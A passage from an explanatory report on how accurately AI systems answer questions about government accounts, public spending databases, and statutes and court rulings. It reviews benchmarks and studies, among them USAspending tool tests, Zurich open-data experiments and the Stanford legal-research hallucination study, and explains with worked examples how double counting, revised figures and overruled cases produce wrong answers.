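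Databricks first used the questions in a competition for 11 university teams, which built agents without seeing the archive in advance. The teams averaged 41.1%, and the winner got 63.3% (57 questions). The best Genie set-up got 60% (54 questions). With only 90 questions, a three-question lead is very weak evidence that one system is better than the other.

Databricks has a commercial interest in these comparisons, because it wrote the test and sells two of the products that did well on it. In the March experiments, agents averaged 50.4% with text from its extraction software, 38.4% with text from Docling, a free alternative, and 31.1% with text from unstructured.io, a commercial rival. Anthropic also reports that every model scores much lower on the raw PDFs, so the general advantage of extracted text is believable, but someone else needs to check the size of Databricks' lead over its rivals.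 The questions are public, so competitors can repeat the work.

### When a published figure is the wrong answer

Governments often revise their accounts, sometimes replacing an early estimate when better information arrives, and both versions stay in print. The Treasury Bulletin for September 2013, for example, gave figures for US liabilities to foreigners in March, May and June of that year, and the December issue revised the figures for all three months. If an agent finds the September issue first, the number it finds will be outdated, even though it comes from an official document and has the right label and date.

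For example, one question in the second benchmark asks for the average annual increase in spending on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, between the fiscal years 1990 and 1994. The model has to fit a regression line through the five annual totals. Each annual statement gives the total for its own year and the total for the year before, with any revisions to the earlier figure. The 1990 total therefore appears in both the 1990 and 1991 statements, and Databricks requires the later version.

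For five consecutive years with totals a, b, c, d and e, the slope of the line is:

slope = (−2a − b + d + 2e) ÷ 10

Suppose, using invented figures, that the totals were first published as $100 billion, $110 billion, $120 billion, $130 billion and $140 billion. The slope is then $10 billion a year. If the next statement raised the fourth total to $132 billion, the slope would become $10.2 billion a year, and an agent that used the first version of every figure would get the question wrong. The answer to the real question must be in millions of dollars to two decimal places, so a revision of just $1 million to the fourth total would change it.

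It is debatable whether the first answer would be wrong in any wider sense. The question is about the "reported" figures, and the first versions were reported. Databricks also names the statements for 1990 to 1994 as the sources, but any revision of the 1994 total would appear in the statement for 1995, so the expected answer may include one unrevised figure. Someone who wanted to know what the government had told the public at the time would need the first version of all five figures. A careful answer would cite the edition each figure came from.

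The agents in *OfficeQA Pro* were told to use the latest revision, but they often stopped at the first plausible value they found. When the researchers tried to make them check for revisions, the agents often searched repeatedly until they reached the limit on how much text they could work with at once. They then lost track of results they had already confirmed and fell back on approximations.

This kind of error would probably also affect ordinary questions about a single figure, such as "What did the government spend on Medicare in 1993?" If officials revised the total, that question has at least two published answers. The error is only as large as the revision, which may be small. The risk is probably greater for recent years, because the latest figures have had the least time for correction and people are most likely to ask about them.

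### How would the models do on simpler questions?

OfficeQA Pro makes models look worse than they would on a random sample of questions about the Treasury's accounts. After removing the questions that models could answer from memory, the researchers tested agents running Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 on the 246 that were left. The 113 questions that both agents answered correctly went into an easy group. The other 133, each of which at least one agent got wrong, became OfficeQA Pro.

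Anthropic reports scores for all 246 questions and for the 133 harder ones, so the score on the 113 easy questions can be calculated by subtraction. Claude Fable 5.1 got 80.2% of the full set right, or about 197 questions, and 69.0% of the harder set, or about 92. It therefore got about 105 of the easy questions right, or 93%. The same calculation gives about 91% for Claude Opus 5.

The scores on the easy questions are a better guide to accuracy on simple lookups than the headline scores, because these questions tend to need fewer pages and more often involve only basic sums. But the selection now favours the model, since two older agents had already answered all these questions correctly. That makes 93% a little disappointing. The newer model may have rounded some answers differently, or agents may not give the same answer every time.

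The agents also had advantages that most people's chatbots lack. Anthropic gave them the archive as extracted text, along with tools for running code. In March, agents that worked from the original PDFs took nearly 24 minutes per question on average and cost from $1.79 to $6.21. On the second benchmark, Claude Fable 5 cost an average of $37.36 per question in Anthropic's own software because it kept trying to extract text from many documents. A free chatbot is unlikely to spend that much on a resident's question about the budget. It will probably run a few web searches instead. In the closest test of that approach, which used much harder questions, no model reached 12%.

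This evidence all concerns one national treasury, which publishes in English and whose accounts are widely available online. A town council's accounts might be easier to report accurately because there are fewer pages to search, or harder because far less has been written about them, so a model that misses the right document has no other source to use.

### Checking a budget by adding it up

Unlike guidance and statutes, accounts contain numbers that are supposed to add up. If the lines in a table don't sum to the printed total, the table contains an error, which a simple program can detect without knowing the correct figures.

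In *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs*, Aggarwal, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) used language models to extract information from documents on the 2020–21 finances of Karnataka, a state in southern India. The documents fill seven volumes and 1,054 pages. They mix English with Kannada, and the Kannada is often encoded wrongly, so a program that copies the text can get gibberish. Tables run across many pages and contain several levels of subtotals.

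The researchers, from Google and the XKDR Forum in Mumbai, first turned every page into an image. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a description of how Indian government accounts are structured, along with some sample pages, and had it write its own instructions for extracting the data. The model then processed the pages in order, receiving the data from the previous page each time so that it could follow tables that continued onto the next page. A separate program realigned any columns that were out of place.

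Then came the arithmetic. Suppose a small (invented) office has the budget below, and the model misreads one digit.

| Line | Printed in the budget | Extracted by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 420 | 426 |
| Travel | 35 | 35 |
| Office costs | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 515 | 515 |

The extracted lines add up to 521, but the extracted total is 515, so the program flags the table for a person to check. It can't identify which of the four numbers is wrong.

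In Karnataka's accounts, the lines matched their total in 1,304 of 1,634 checks (80%). Totals printed in two different tables matched each other in 648 of 677 checks (96%). Overall, 1,952 of 2,311 checks passed (84%). The 359 failures average about one for every three pages, which is manageable to check by hand for a document this size.

The 84% isn't a measure of accuracy, because Aggarwal and colleagues had no correct copy of the data to compare with. The share of individual figures that the model read correctly may be a good deal higher. In one example from the first volume, a total failed because only two of its four columns added up. A table with five lines, a total and four columns passes only if all 24 figures are right. If errors were spread at random, an 80% pass rate on such tables would mean that about 99% of the figures were correct.

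But a table can pass this check and still contain errors. If the model swaps the figures for travel and office costs, the lines still add up to 515. If it reads a whole table in crore (ten million rupees) when the figures are in lakh (a hundred thousand), the sums still work, but every figure is a hundred times too big. If it misses a table completely, there may be nothing to check, although a comparison with another table might reveal the gap. A faithful copy can also fail the check if the government made a mistake in its own total or rounded the lines separately.

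Addition also can't show whether a figure answers the question. The four columns in the Karnataka example are the actual accounts for 2018–19, the original budget for 2019–20, the revised estimate for 2019–20, and the budget for 2020–21. Two of these columns give official figures for 2019–20, but neither shows what the state actually spent that year, which has to come from a later document. A chatbot that gave either figure as the amount spent would be wrong, even though the column it came from adds up.

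## How often are answers about public contracts and spending data wrong?

Several governments run chatbots for questions about public contracts, but there is very little public evidence on how often the answers are wrong. Open Contracting Partnership's July 2026 survey of AI in procurement includes chatbots in the Dominican Republic, Paraguay, India and Estonia. The Dominican chatbot, Lici Compras RD, works on WhatsApp and Telegram. People can use it to check a supplier's registration, look up past awards and download tender documents, according to Diario Digital's *La herramienta también está disponible en Telegram* (2025). India's GeMAI works by voice and text in ten Indian languages, and Estonia's Jüri handles routine questions from buyers and suppliers.

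The survey gives no error rate for any of these, or for Paraguay's ChatDNCP. The agencies behind Lici Compras RD, ChatDNCP and Jüri don't appear to have published one elsewhere.

The survey's one performance figure, that Jüri "resolves 83% of routine queries", isn't an accuracy rate. The survey doesn't define "resolves", but customer service teams often count a query as resolved when the person doesn't go on to contact staff. By that measure, if 100 suppliers asked routine questions and 83 didn't contact staff afterwards, the resolution rate would be 83% even if Jüri had given ten of those 83 the wrong deadline. The figure also excludes queries classed as non-routine.

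The nearest substitutes are tests of prototypes on US federal spending data, Zurich's open data and Greek administrative decisions.

### How real entries add up to a false total

A query interface needs five steps to answer a question from a database. Take the invented council contract, awarded at £1.2m and later amended to £1.5m, with £0.9m paid so far. The council keeps payments in one table and contract values in another, which looks like this:

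| contract_id | entry | value |
|---|---|---|
| C-104 | Award | 1,200,000 |
| C-104 | Amendment | 1,500,000 |

The resident asks, "What did the council spend on this contract?"

1. **Choose the dataset.** The model picks the table of contract values, because the question mentions a contract.
2. **Match words to fields.** It takes "spend" to mean the `value` column and "this contract" to mean C-104.
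3. **Write the query.** In SQL, the usual language for querying databases, it writes `SELECT SUM(value) FROM contract_values WHERE contract_id = 'C-104'`.
4. **Run it.** The database returns 2,700,000.
5. **Put the result into words.** The model replies, "The council has spent £2.7m on this contract."

The £2.7m figure is three times what the council has paid and £1.2m more than it has agreed to pay. The model went wrong at the second step, when it matched "spend" to contract values, and again at the third, when it added the original award to an amendment that already included it. The database still did the sum correctly, and a link to the table would lead to both entries, which are official.

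If the council's amendment entries recorded only the change in value, the second row would contain £0.3m and the same query would return £1.5m, which is the contract's current value, though still not what the council has paid. Some databases do need to be added up this way. USAspending, the official database of US federal contracts, grants and loans, contains negative amounts where an agency has reduced an earlier commitment, perhaps because a project cost less than expected. A model that drops the negative rows because they look like errors will report too high a total. A column name such as "value" doesn't show whether each row holds the full value or only a change, so a query that works for one database can be wrong for another.

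Framework agreements can produce much larger errors. A framework lets public bodies buy from approved suppliers over several years, often up to a maximum value. Suppose a framework has five suppliers and a £10m maximum, and the database repeats that maximum in each supplier's row. A query that adds up the column returns £50m, even though actual spending may still be zero.

Inconsistent supplier names tend to make totals too low. If one department enters "Harlow Cleaning Ltd" and another enters "Harlow Cleaning Limited", a search for either name misses the other department's contracts, and a ranking of the biggest suppliers puts the company too low. Company numbers would solve this if every department entered them. According to Open Contracting Partnership, Britain's anti-fraud platform, SNAP, uses software to link records that belong to the same organisation. A chatbot connected directly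 to one department's spreadsheet probably has no such software.

### When the database returns nothing

A model may also report "The council has no contracts with this supplier" when its query returns no rows. An empty result doesn't prove this, because the contract may be missing from the database, or the model may have misspelled the supplier's name or searched the wrong year.

USAspending has several gaps. Agencies have to report awards above $25,000 but can choose whether to report smaller ones. Defence data appears after a 90-day delay, and some of it never appears. The ordinary search goes back only to October 2007, although people can download data from as early as October 2000. If someone asks in August about a defence contract reportedly signed in July, they should expect an empty result whether or not the contract exists.

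A faithful answer to that question would say that USAspending shows no such contract, and that a contract signed in July would probably not appear yet. The model needs information about the delay to give this answer, and the rows it searched don't include it.

Long results can cause a similar problem. Many databases send results one page at a time, and a model that adds up only the first page gets a total that is too low. US government technologists building tools for USAspending found that the Claude desktop app seemed to limit each result to about one megabyte. They recommend that the software fetch every page when the model is unlikely to do so itself.

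### The test on US federal spending

Those technologists belonged to the US Digital Corps, a federal fellowship for early-career workers, and their study is the closest thing to a direct measurement of how well chatbots report public spending. *Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data* describes a July 2025 test in which Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues asked the free versions of ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) and Gemini (2.5 Flash) 22 questions about USAspending, ten times each. Seven questions were about how the database works, such as what counts as an award. Six asked for data, such as how much the accountancy firm Ernst & Young received from the US health department's inspector general in 2023, and nine asked for comparisons or trends.

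Both chatbots correctly answered every question about how the database works but none of the requests for data. In most of these failures, they told the user how to look up the figure instead of giving one. When they did give a figure, it sometimes came from an old news article or audit report. USAspending's figures load only after the browser runs a program on the page, and Mendoza and colleagues think the chatbots' search tools couldn't run it.

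When the researchers then pasted the relevant data into the chat, ChatGPT gave the correct figure every time, though they tested only six USAspending questions this way. ChatGPT's main problem was therefore finding the data.

To fix it, they used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 for connecting models to other software. An MCP server gives the model a set of tools, each with a description of what it does and what information it needs. The model chooses a tool, such as one that returns an agency's spending for a given year, and fills in the agency and the year. The tool then sends the request to the database. This is safer than having the model write the whole query, because people who know the database can write most of it in advance.

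In August 2025 the researchers connected Claude Sonnet 4 to USAspending in this way and asked it 19 questions that their tools covered. It got 17 right (89.5%), one partly right, and one wrong because the part of USAspending that handles congressional districts was down.

The 89.5% probably overstates how well Claude retrieved spending data. Seven of the 19 questions were about how the database works, and ChatGPT and Gemini had answered all seven correctly without any tools. If Claude also got those seven right, it got 10 of the other 12 right, or 83%.

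Some of the answer key is also loose. One question is which states had the largest year-on-year increase in disaster spending. According to the key, there is no easy way to answer this, and the figure it gives is California's total for the past year, $186 billion, rather than an increase. Another question is which agencies have the biggest gap between the money they committed and the money they spent, and the key lists two departments and a scale of "hundreds of billions". A model could get credit for a vague answer to either question.

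Three further questions needed data that the tools couldn't reach. On some of these, Claude misused a tool and gave a wrong answer where it had previously given no answer.

In the report, accuracy rose from 18% to 95% across USAspending and a simpler health dataset. The 95% appears to be the unweighted average of 89.5% on USAspending and 100% on ten questions about the health data. The government's announcement, *USDC Fellows publish report on using AI to access federal open data* (2026), describes this 77-percentage-point rise as an improvement "by 95%".

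Most people who ask a chatbot about federal spending don't have this set-up. In 2025 a user had to find a suitable server, often run it on their own computer, and configure a chatbot to use it. Some servers were also unofficial, including one for USAspending. The models are now more than a year old, and current chatbots are probably better at getting data out of difficult websites. But an early test of a chatbot that could operate a browser suggests that access to a website isn't enough to get the right answer. The chatbot loaded USAspending but set the wrong filters, and it gave a wrong answer after more than 16 minutes. The MCP version answered correctly in about a minute.

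### Zurich's open data

A larger test used data from the city of Zurich, mostly about subjects such as population, buildings and transport. In *OGD4All*, Siebenmann, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) built a system that first searches the descriptions of 430 datasets for any that could answer the user's question. If it finds none, it reports this to the user and stops. Otherwise, a model writes a short Python program to analyse the datasets, runs it, checks the output and tries again if necessary.

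The benchmark has 169 questions with known answers and 30 that the city's data can't answer. Nearly a third of the answerable questions require combining two or more datasets. Of the 11 models the researchers compared, GPT-4.1 did best. It found 94% of the relevant datasets, rejected almost all the unanswerable questions, and got 98.2% of the answerable ones right. GPT-4.1-mini, a cheaper version, got 91.7% right, while four models from other families or with openly available weights scored between 61% and 69%.

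Siebenmann and colleagues measured the 98.2% after giving the models the correct datasets. Failed searches therefore don't lower it, and it isn't the share of questions a resident would have got answered correctly. They don't report a score for the whole process. Multiplying 94% by 98.2% gives about 92%, but this is only a rough guide, since a question that needs two datasets can fail if the search finds just one.

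The answerable questions also come from only 70 templates, with details such as the district changed. A model that can answer one version of a question can probably answer the others, so the 169 results are not fully independent.

The researchers suggest that current models can reliably handle typical short questions about open data. Their results support this for clear questions, since they worded each one to have exactly one right answer. They didn't test ambiguous questions, such as "What did the council spend on this contract?"

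GPT-4.1's errors came from things like misreading the user's intent or the limits of the data, and none involved made-up data. When asked what percentage of all public parking spaces were disabled spaces, the model consistently got the figure slightly wrong because the datasets overlapped. As with the £2.7m error, the program ran correctly on official data but didn't account for how the entries related to each other. The system displays the program, so anyone who can read Python could find the mistake, but most residents can't.

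### Adding up Greek government decisions

Many public spending records are documents rather than rows in a table. Greek public bodies must publish their administrative decisions, including procurement decisions, on the Diavgeia website, which has more than 71 million. In *A Greek Government Decisions Dataset for Public-Sector Analysis and Insight*, Antoniou, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025) downloaded about a million decisions from 2021 and built a chatbot that searches a subset of them by keyword. The search passes up to eight decisions to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which writes an answer and cites the decisions' reference codes.

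The researchers had another model write a question and a reference answer for each of 500 decisions. They counted the chatbot's reply as right if software rated it at least 70% similar in meaning to the reference answer, and 333 replies (66.6%) passed. This is a weak test for spending data, because a reply can pass with two digits of an amount swapped. The replies averaged 67% on a separate measure of whether the amounts matched.

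Antoniou and colleagues also checked 20 answers by hand. For each of five public bodies, they asked how many decisions there were, how much money was involved in total, who had signed the decisions and what the decisions were about. Fourteen answers were fully right, three were partly right and three were wrong. They report 85% accuracy and say that partly right answers count for half, but that formula gives 77.5%. They would get 85% by giving full credit for the partly right answers.

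Accuracy varied widely by type of question, which the overall score doesn't show. The chatbot got all five questions about signatories and all five about topics right, but it gave fully right answers to only four of the ten questions about counts and totals, which someone asking about public spending would care about most.

These totals also covered very few decisions, since none of the five bodies had more than six in the system. For the state dance school, the chatbot correctly added five amounts to get €73,225.56. The Aristotle University of Thessaloniki has 24,997 decisions among the million that the researchers collected. A system that passes the model eight documents at a time can't add up the university's spending, however good the model is. It would add up only the eight decisions it had found, and the answer might not mention the rest.

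A query interface could add up all 24,997 amounts if someone had extracted them into a table, but the total might not be what the university spent. If one decision approves a purchase and another authorises payment for it, a simple sum counts the money twice.

### Are half of all database queries wrong?

The Open Knowledge Foundation wrote in an April 2026 post that commercial models are about 50% accurate at writing database queries, and optimised systems up to 80%. It doesn't name the test behind either figure, so we can't easily tell what kind of questions the figures cover or how old they are. It also warns that developers may have tuned their systems to the best-known benchmarks, in which case even 80% would be too optimistic for unfamiliar data.

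GPT-4.1's results show how much the set-up matters. In the US study, ChatGPT running GPT-4.1 produced a valid data request only 17% of the time when the researchers asked it to write one without tools. In Zurich, the same model wrote programs that gave the right answer 98.2% of the time. The tasks were different, but the model also had more help in Zurich. It had the right datasets and descriptions of their fields, and it could run its program, read any error message and fix the problem.

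Error messages help only with queries that fail to run. The query that produced £2.7m has no error a database could detect, so letting the model try again wouldn't help unless it was told that the amendment included the award. The 50% figure may well be out of date for writing valid SQL, but valid queries can still return wrong answers.

### What the columns mean

The Open Knowledge Foundation has been running pilots with the governments of Brazil and Uruguay to test whether MCP can make answers from public data more trustworthy. The results could matter well beyond those countries because the pilots work with CKAN, the software behind most of the world's public data portals.

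Brazil's pilot covers parliamentary amendments, one of the most requested datasets on its portal, and Uruguay's covers the national energy balance. Neither uses contract data. In both countries, developers tested the pilot with questions that officials supplied and that people often ask.

Open Knowledge Foundation's *MCP for open data portals* (2026) describes connecting the model to the data as fairly easy and explaining what the data meant as harder. Someone had to work out what the Brazilian dataset counts as an amendment and whether the different types are comparable. For the Uruguayan data, they had to establish whether energy "imports" include energy that only passes through the country, and whether the figures were provisional or final. Neither a developer nor a model can safely guess any of this from a column name.

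In one test, the Uruguayan system cited "climate factors" when explaining a change in the energy figures. The dataset contained nothing about the climate, so the system had invented this explanation, although it may have been true. A link to the dataset would have confirmed the figures without alerting the reader to the unsupported explanation.

US data can be misread in the same way. The answer key for USAspending lists Indiana's 7th congressional district, which covers most of Indianapolis, as receiving the most money in 2023, with $127.5 billion, or $170,118 per resident. A large organisation based there probably received money that it then spent around the country. A chatbot that repeated the figure would be faithful to the database, but a reader could easily conclude that the government had spent $170,118 on each person in the district.

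A missing explanation can lead chatbots to the wrong data, as happened with the health dataset in the US study. Because of a two-year lag, the dataset's 2024 release contains data collected in 2022. When the researchers asked for figures from 2022, the chatbots typically looked in the 2022 release and got the wrong ones. ChatGPT's answers about this dataset were wrong 73% of the time. Once the researchers had built tools that accounted for the lag, Claude picked the right year every time. The tools also gave Claude direct access to the data, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the explanation of the lag.

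For the council contract, a useful description of the `value` column might read: "Total contract value after this entry, excluding VAT. Do not add entries with the same contract ID. For money paid, use the payments table." That would probably prevent the £2.7m answer, but someone at the council would have to write it and update it if the finance department changed how it recorded amendments.

There are no error rates from the pilots yet. Kannika, who works on the project, wrote in the forum thread *Is traceability enough when AI answers questions about open data?* that the team had finished testing and was evaluating the results. Others in the thread have reached similar conclusions about documentation. The team behind Open Data Nepal, an independent portal with its own AI assistant, recommends describing every field, including its units and any abbreviations. It also has the database do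 all the calculations and says this makes the answers more reliable, but it gives no figures.

A developer working with local governments around Pittsburgh has taken a more cautious approach, with a tool that writes a program anyone can rerun. A second model reviews the draft answer, and people can correct it before approving it. For now only staff can use the tool, partly so that nobody outside gets a wrong answer.

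### Why data standards still matter

Open Contracting Partnership argues that AI makes structured data faster and cheaper to produce but doesn't remove the need for it, even if models can read messy documents. The organisation promotes its own data standard, so it has an interest in this view, but the Greek results support it. A chatbot that reads eight documents at a time can't total thousands of contracts, while a database can do so easily if the amounts are in the right columns.

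Without a shared standard, every council also has to explain its own columns, and every developer has to build tools to match. The Open Contracting Data Standard keeps awards and contracts in separate entries, so a tool built for it can take the current value directly from the contract entry, without adding figures together, for any publisher that follows the standard properly.

Some publishers won't follow the standard properly. A department that lists its purchase orders as extra contracts will still cause double counting, and contracts that nobody entered will still be missing. If an agency uses a model to turn old PDFs into structured data, the model's reading errors also go into the database, where they look as official as everything else.

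Developers can reduce the risk further by leaving less for the model to work out. Mendoza and colleagues recommend building a few capable tools rather than one for every database function, and keeping calculations in the software that serves the data. For the council, a single tool could take a contract number and return "awarded: £1.2m; current value: £1.5m; paid to date: £0.9m", along with the date of the latest payment. The model would not need to add anything up. It could still wrongly answer "What did the council spend?" with £1.5m, but the tool's output would also include the right figure, £0.9m, clearly labelled.

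## How often are answers about statutes and court decisions wrong?

Researchers have tested legal answers more thoroughly than answers about public contracts, but most of the tests covered research tools sold to lawyers. In the best-known test, from 2024, those tools gave a false or wrongly sourced answer to between 17% and 33% of questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without looking up sources. Later tests used such different questions and marking rules that their results can't simply replace these figures.

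Law is also hard to report accurately because a genuine, official passage may not be the law that governs the question. A higher court may have overruled it, or it may apply only in another state.

### The Stanford study

Magesh and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, put together 202 legal questions for *Hallucination-Free?*. They registered the questions publicly before testing, so they couldn't later pick the ones that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, including some from practice bar exams, 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

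Between March and May 2024, they put the questions to three tools that search for documents before answering. Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, from Thomson Reuters, search cases and statutes. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, searches only guides and articles by the company's own lawyers. GPT-4 answered the same questions without searching for documents.

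The researchers marked every answer by hand as correct, incorrect or a refusal. A single false statement, however minor, made the whole answer incorrect. They then checked whether the sources behind each correct answer supported its main claims. Another marker, working only from the written instructions, reached the same final verdict on 85% of 48 sampled answers.

The table uses the study's counts. "Accurate" answers are correct and supported by their sources. "Hallucinated" answers are incorrect or cite sources that don't support them. "Incomplete" answers are refusals or correct answers without sources, and the last column excludes them.

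| Tool | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete | Hallucinated, if complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% | 18% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% | 25% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 17% | 63% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 43% | 8% | 47% |

Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the second column only because it rarely gave a complete answer. When it did, it was wrong about as often as GPT-4.

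Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer has more chances to contain a false statement. If every word had the same risk of error, Lexis+ AI answers of Westlaw's length would have failed about 31% of the time instead of 21%. Length could therefore explain a bit under half of the gap between their failure rates.

GPT-4 was also at a disadvantage, because the researchers told it to cite case law and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably turned some refusals into wrong answers. Even so, it hallucinated on only one of 20 questions about well-established rules, such as the four factors that decide fair use in copyright, while Westlaw's tool hallucinated on nine. On 11 questions about recent changes in the law, GPT-4 hallucinated nine times and Lexis+ AI three times. The samples are small, but the results fit what one would expect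 of a model that reproduces famous rules well and has no information about recent rulings.

Magesh and colleagues chose hard questions on purpose, and they warn that their figures don't estimate how often lawyers get wrong answers in everyday use.

### A real case cited for the opposite of what it held

Someone who obtains a loan by fraud may have to repay the lender, minus any part of the lost property that the lender has recovered. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the claim that a lender who receives the collateral, such as a house, has recovered part of the loan money. But the Court held that the lost property is the money the bank lost, so receiving the collateral does not count as recovering any of it.

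The case is real and deals with exactly the right subject, so a lawyer who only checked that it existed would be reassured.

Lexis+ AI made a similar mistake about a Missouri law against sleeping on state-owned land. It described the law as still in force and cited *Byrd v. State*, the case in which Missouri's Supreme Court struck it down. Judges have to describe a law before they rule on it, so a judgment that strikes down a law often states it clearly.

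The tools tended to go wrong at different stages. Failure to find the best sources contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Faulty reasoning contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations, often when the documents it had found looked relevant.

### The publishers' objections

The first version of the study, published in May 2024, had no results for Westlaw's tool. It compared Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI. Thomson Reuters objected that Ask Practical Law AI wasn't meant for researching cases and statutes, and LawNext, a legal technology news site, agreed that the comparison was unfair. One of the errors the study highlighted was Ask Practical Law AI's answer to a question about why Justice Ginsburg dissented in the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage case. She hadn't dissented, but the tool accepted the false premise. When a law firm's head of knowledge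 services put the question to Westlaw's tool, it corrected the mistake.

Daniel Ho, one of the study's authors, replied that Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. The company then granted access, and the team added the results on 30 May, according to *AI on Trial* (2024), a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. The Westlaw tool gave accurate answers about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but also hallucinated about twice as often.

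A second dispute was about the word "hallucination". A Thomson Reuters executive had said that searching for documents first reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero". LawNext pointed out that, in context, the executive was talking about made-up cases and statutes in answers from Westlaw's tool. The 33% figure doesn't disprove that narrower claim, because Magesh and colleagues describe outright fabrication as only occasional.

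LexisNexis also said that the study used a broad definition and that its own analysis found a much lower rate. It advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations", meaning that each link led to a real document. The Missouri answer would meet that standard. The researchers replied that a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question would meet it too.

LexisNexis's argument about timing was stronger, since it released an upgraded version in late April 2024, as testing of its tool was ending. The researchers accept that their results don't cover the upgrade. Every product version in the study is now more than two years old, so the 17% and 33% figures shouldn't be quoted as current error rates.

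### Unemployment law in fifty states

In a newer study of statutes, *AI for Statutory Simplification*, Hariri and Ho (2025) tested models on yes/no questions about states' unemployment insurance laws, such as whether a state allows claimants to have state income tax withheld from their benefits. The questions come from LaborBench, a benchmark they built from a 200-page comparison of those laws that lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend about six months compiling.

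Three models answering from memory averaged 54% accuracy, barely better than a coin toss. Five models that could search state statutes and regulations averaged 66%, and the best combination of search system and model reached 72%. Most of the models were small or cheap, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and all are now old.

A model can also answer a yes/no question correctly for the wrong reason, so the researchers checked the citations in 30 outputs by hand. The search had found the right provision for 93% of the outputs, but the model cited it in only 73%. About one in five of the outputs with the right citation still gave the wrong answer.

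In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) put 1,647 of these questions to commercial tools advertised as comparing the law across all 50 states. Lexis+ AI got 64% right and Westlaw AI 58%. Westlaw AI found 91% of the provisions in the answer key, but only half of its "yes" answers were right. Lexis+ AI answered "yes" much less often and missed 71% of the provisions.

The published error counts suggest that the right answer was "yes" about 42% of the time. If so, a program that answered "no" to everything would have scored 58%, the same as Westlaw AI. The comparison is slightly unfair to Westlaw AI, which accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut much of the explanation that the other tools received.

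Lexis+ AI also gave different answers depending on how many states it was asked about at once. In a check of 24 questions, asking about three states at a time instead of all 50 changed half of the answers and raised accuracy from 66% to 83%.

A third tool, STARA, which some of the same researchers had built, did much better, with 83%. When they examined the 181 "yes" answers from STARA that appeared to be wrong, they found that 135 were right and that the government's lawyers had missed the provision. A chatbot that faithfully repeated the Department of Labor's comparison would have been wrong about the law on all 135 points.

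With those answers corrected, STARA's score rises to 92%. That may be slightly too high, since any provision that both STARA and the lawyers missed still counts as a right answer. The researchers didn't fully correct the commercial tools' scores, but doing so probably wouldn't improve them much. In a check of three questions, only five of Westlaw AI's 47 apparent false alarms turned out to be right, as did three of Lexis+ AI's eight.

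### When the text is real but isn't the law

Repealed rules often remain in published legal codes. When asked how Michigan calculates weekly unemployment benefits, STARA returned a rule from the state's code that sets them at 67% of the person's average after-tax weekly wage. That rule applies only to benefit years that began before October 2000, and STARA's answer included that date. Afane and colleagues acknowledge that their question didn't specify whether expired rules should count, but someone who has just lost their job would want the current rule.

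Outdated court rulings are harder to spot than outdated statutes, because a later case can overturn a ruling without changing its text. The legal research tool Ask Practical Law AI, for example, applied the "undue burden" test to abortion restrictions after the Supreme Court had abandoned it. All three articles the tool cited discuss the reversal, and one has "Overturning of *Roe v. Wade*" in its title.

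Westlaw marks overruled cases with a red flag, and its AI tool didn't seem to cite flagged cases. But it sometimes repeated statements from them without a citation. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool wrote its text first and then added citations, leaving out the flagged cases. If so, a feature meant to keep overruled law out of answers instead removed the citations that would have shown readers it was overruled.

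Laws also differ from place to place. STARA cited the wrong state's law only twice, but its questions always named the state. People may not mention where they live, which probably makes mistakes like the UK-wide answers in Full Fact's test more likely.

A judgment includes text other than the court's ruling, such as the losing side's arguments and dissents by judges who disagreed. A search tool could easily retrieve a dissent, because it discusses the same facts as the majority opinion in similar words. Magesh and colleagues list 20 errors in their tables. None is identified as a dissent mistaken for the ruling, but some are similar. In one, Westlaw's tool reported that an appeals court had found a federal statute unconstitutional, when the court had rejected the defendant's argument that it was. In another, the tool gave the decision of a panel of appeal judges that the full court later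 overruled.

Omitted exceptions are just as hard to spot. A US evidence rule allows a court to hear a "dying declaration", a statement by someone who believed they were about to die. The rule applies only in homicide prosecutions and civil cases, so a defendant in a robbery trial could not rely on it. Ask Practical Law AI's answer was that the rule was common in homicide cases but could in theory apply to any case.

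### Two thousand court decisions

Invented cases get much more publicity than any of these errors. In 2023 a New York judge penalised two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about fake citations and other content invented by AI (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

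*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that by 17 November 2026 the database held more than 2,000 decisions from around the world, most of them involving people who represented themselves. Stanford CIS's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* gives an earlier count of 712, about 90% of them from 2025. A separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

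These counts can't be turned into an error rate because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI. Two thousand bad filings would be 1% of 200,000 but 10% of 20,000. The true number of bad filings is also higher than 2,000 by an unknown amount, since the database includes only those that someone noticed and a court wrote about.

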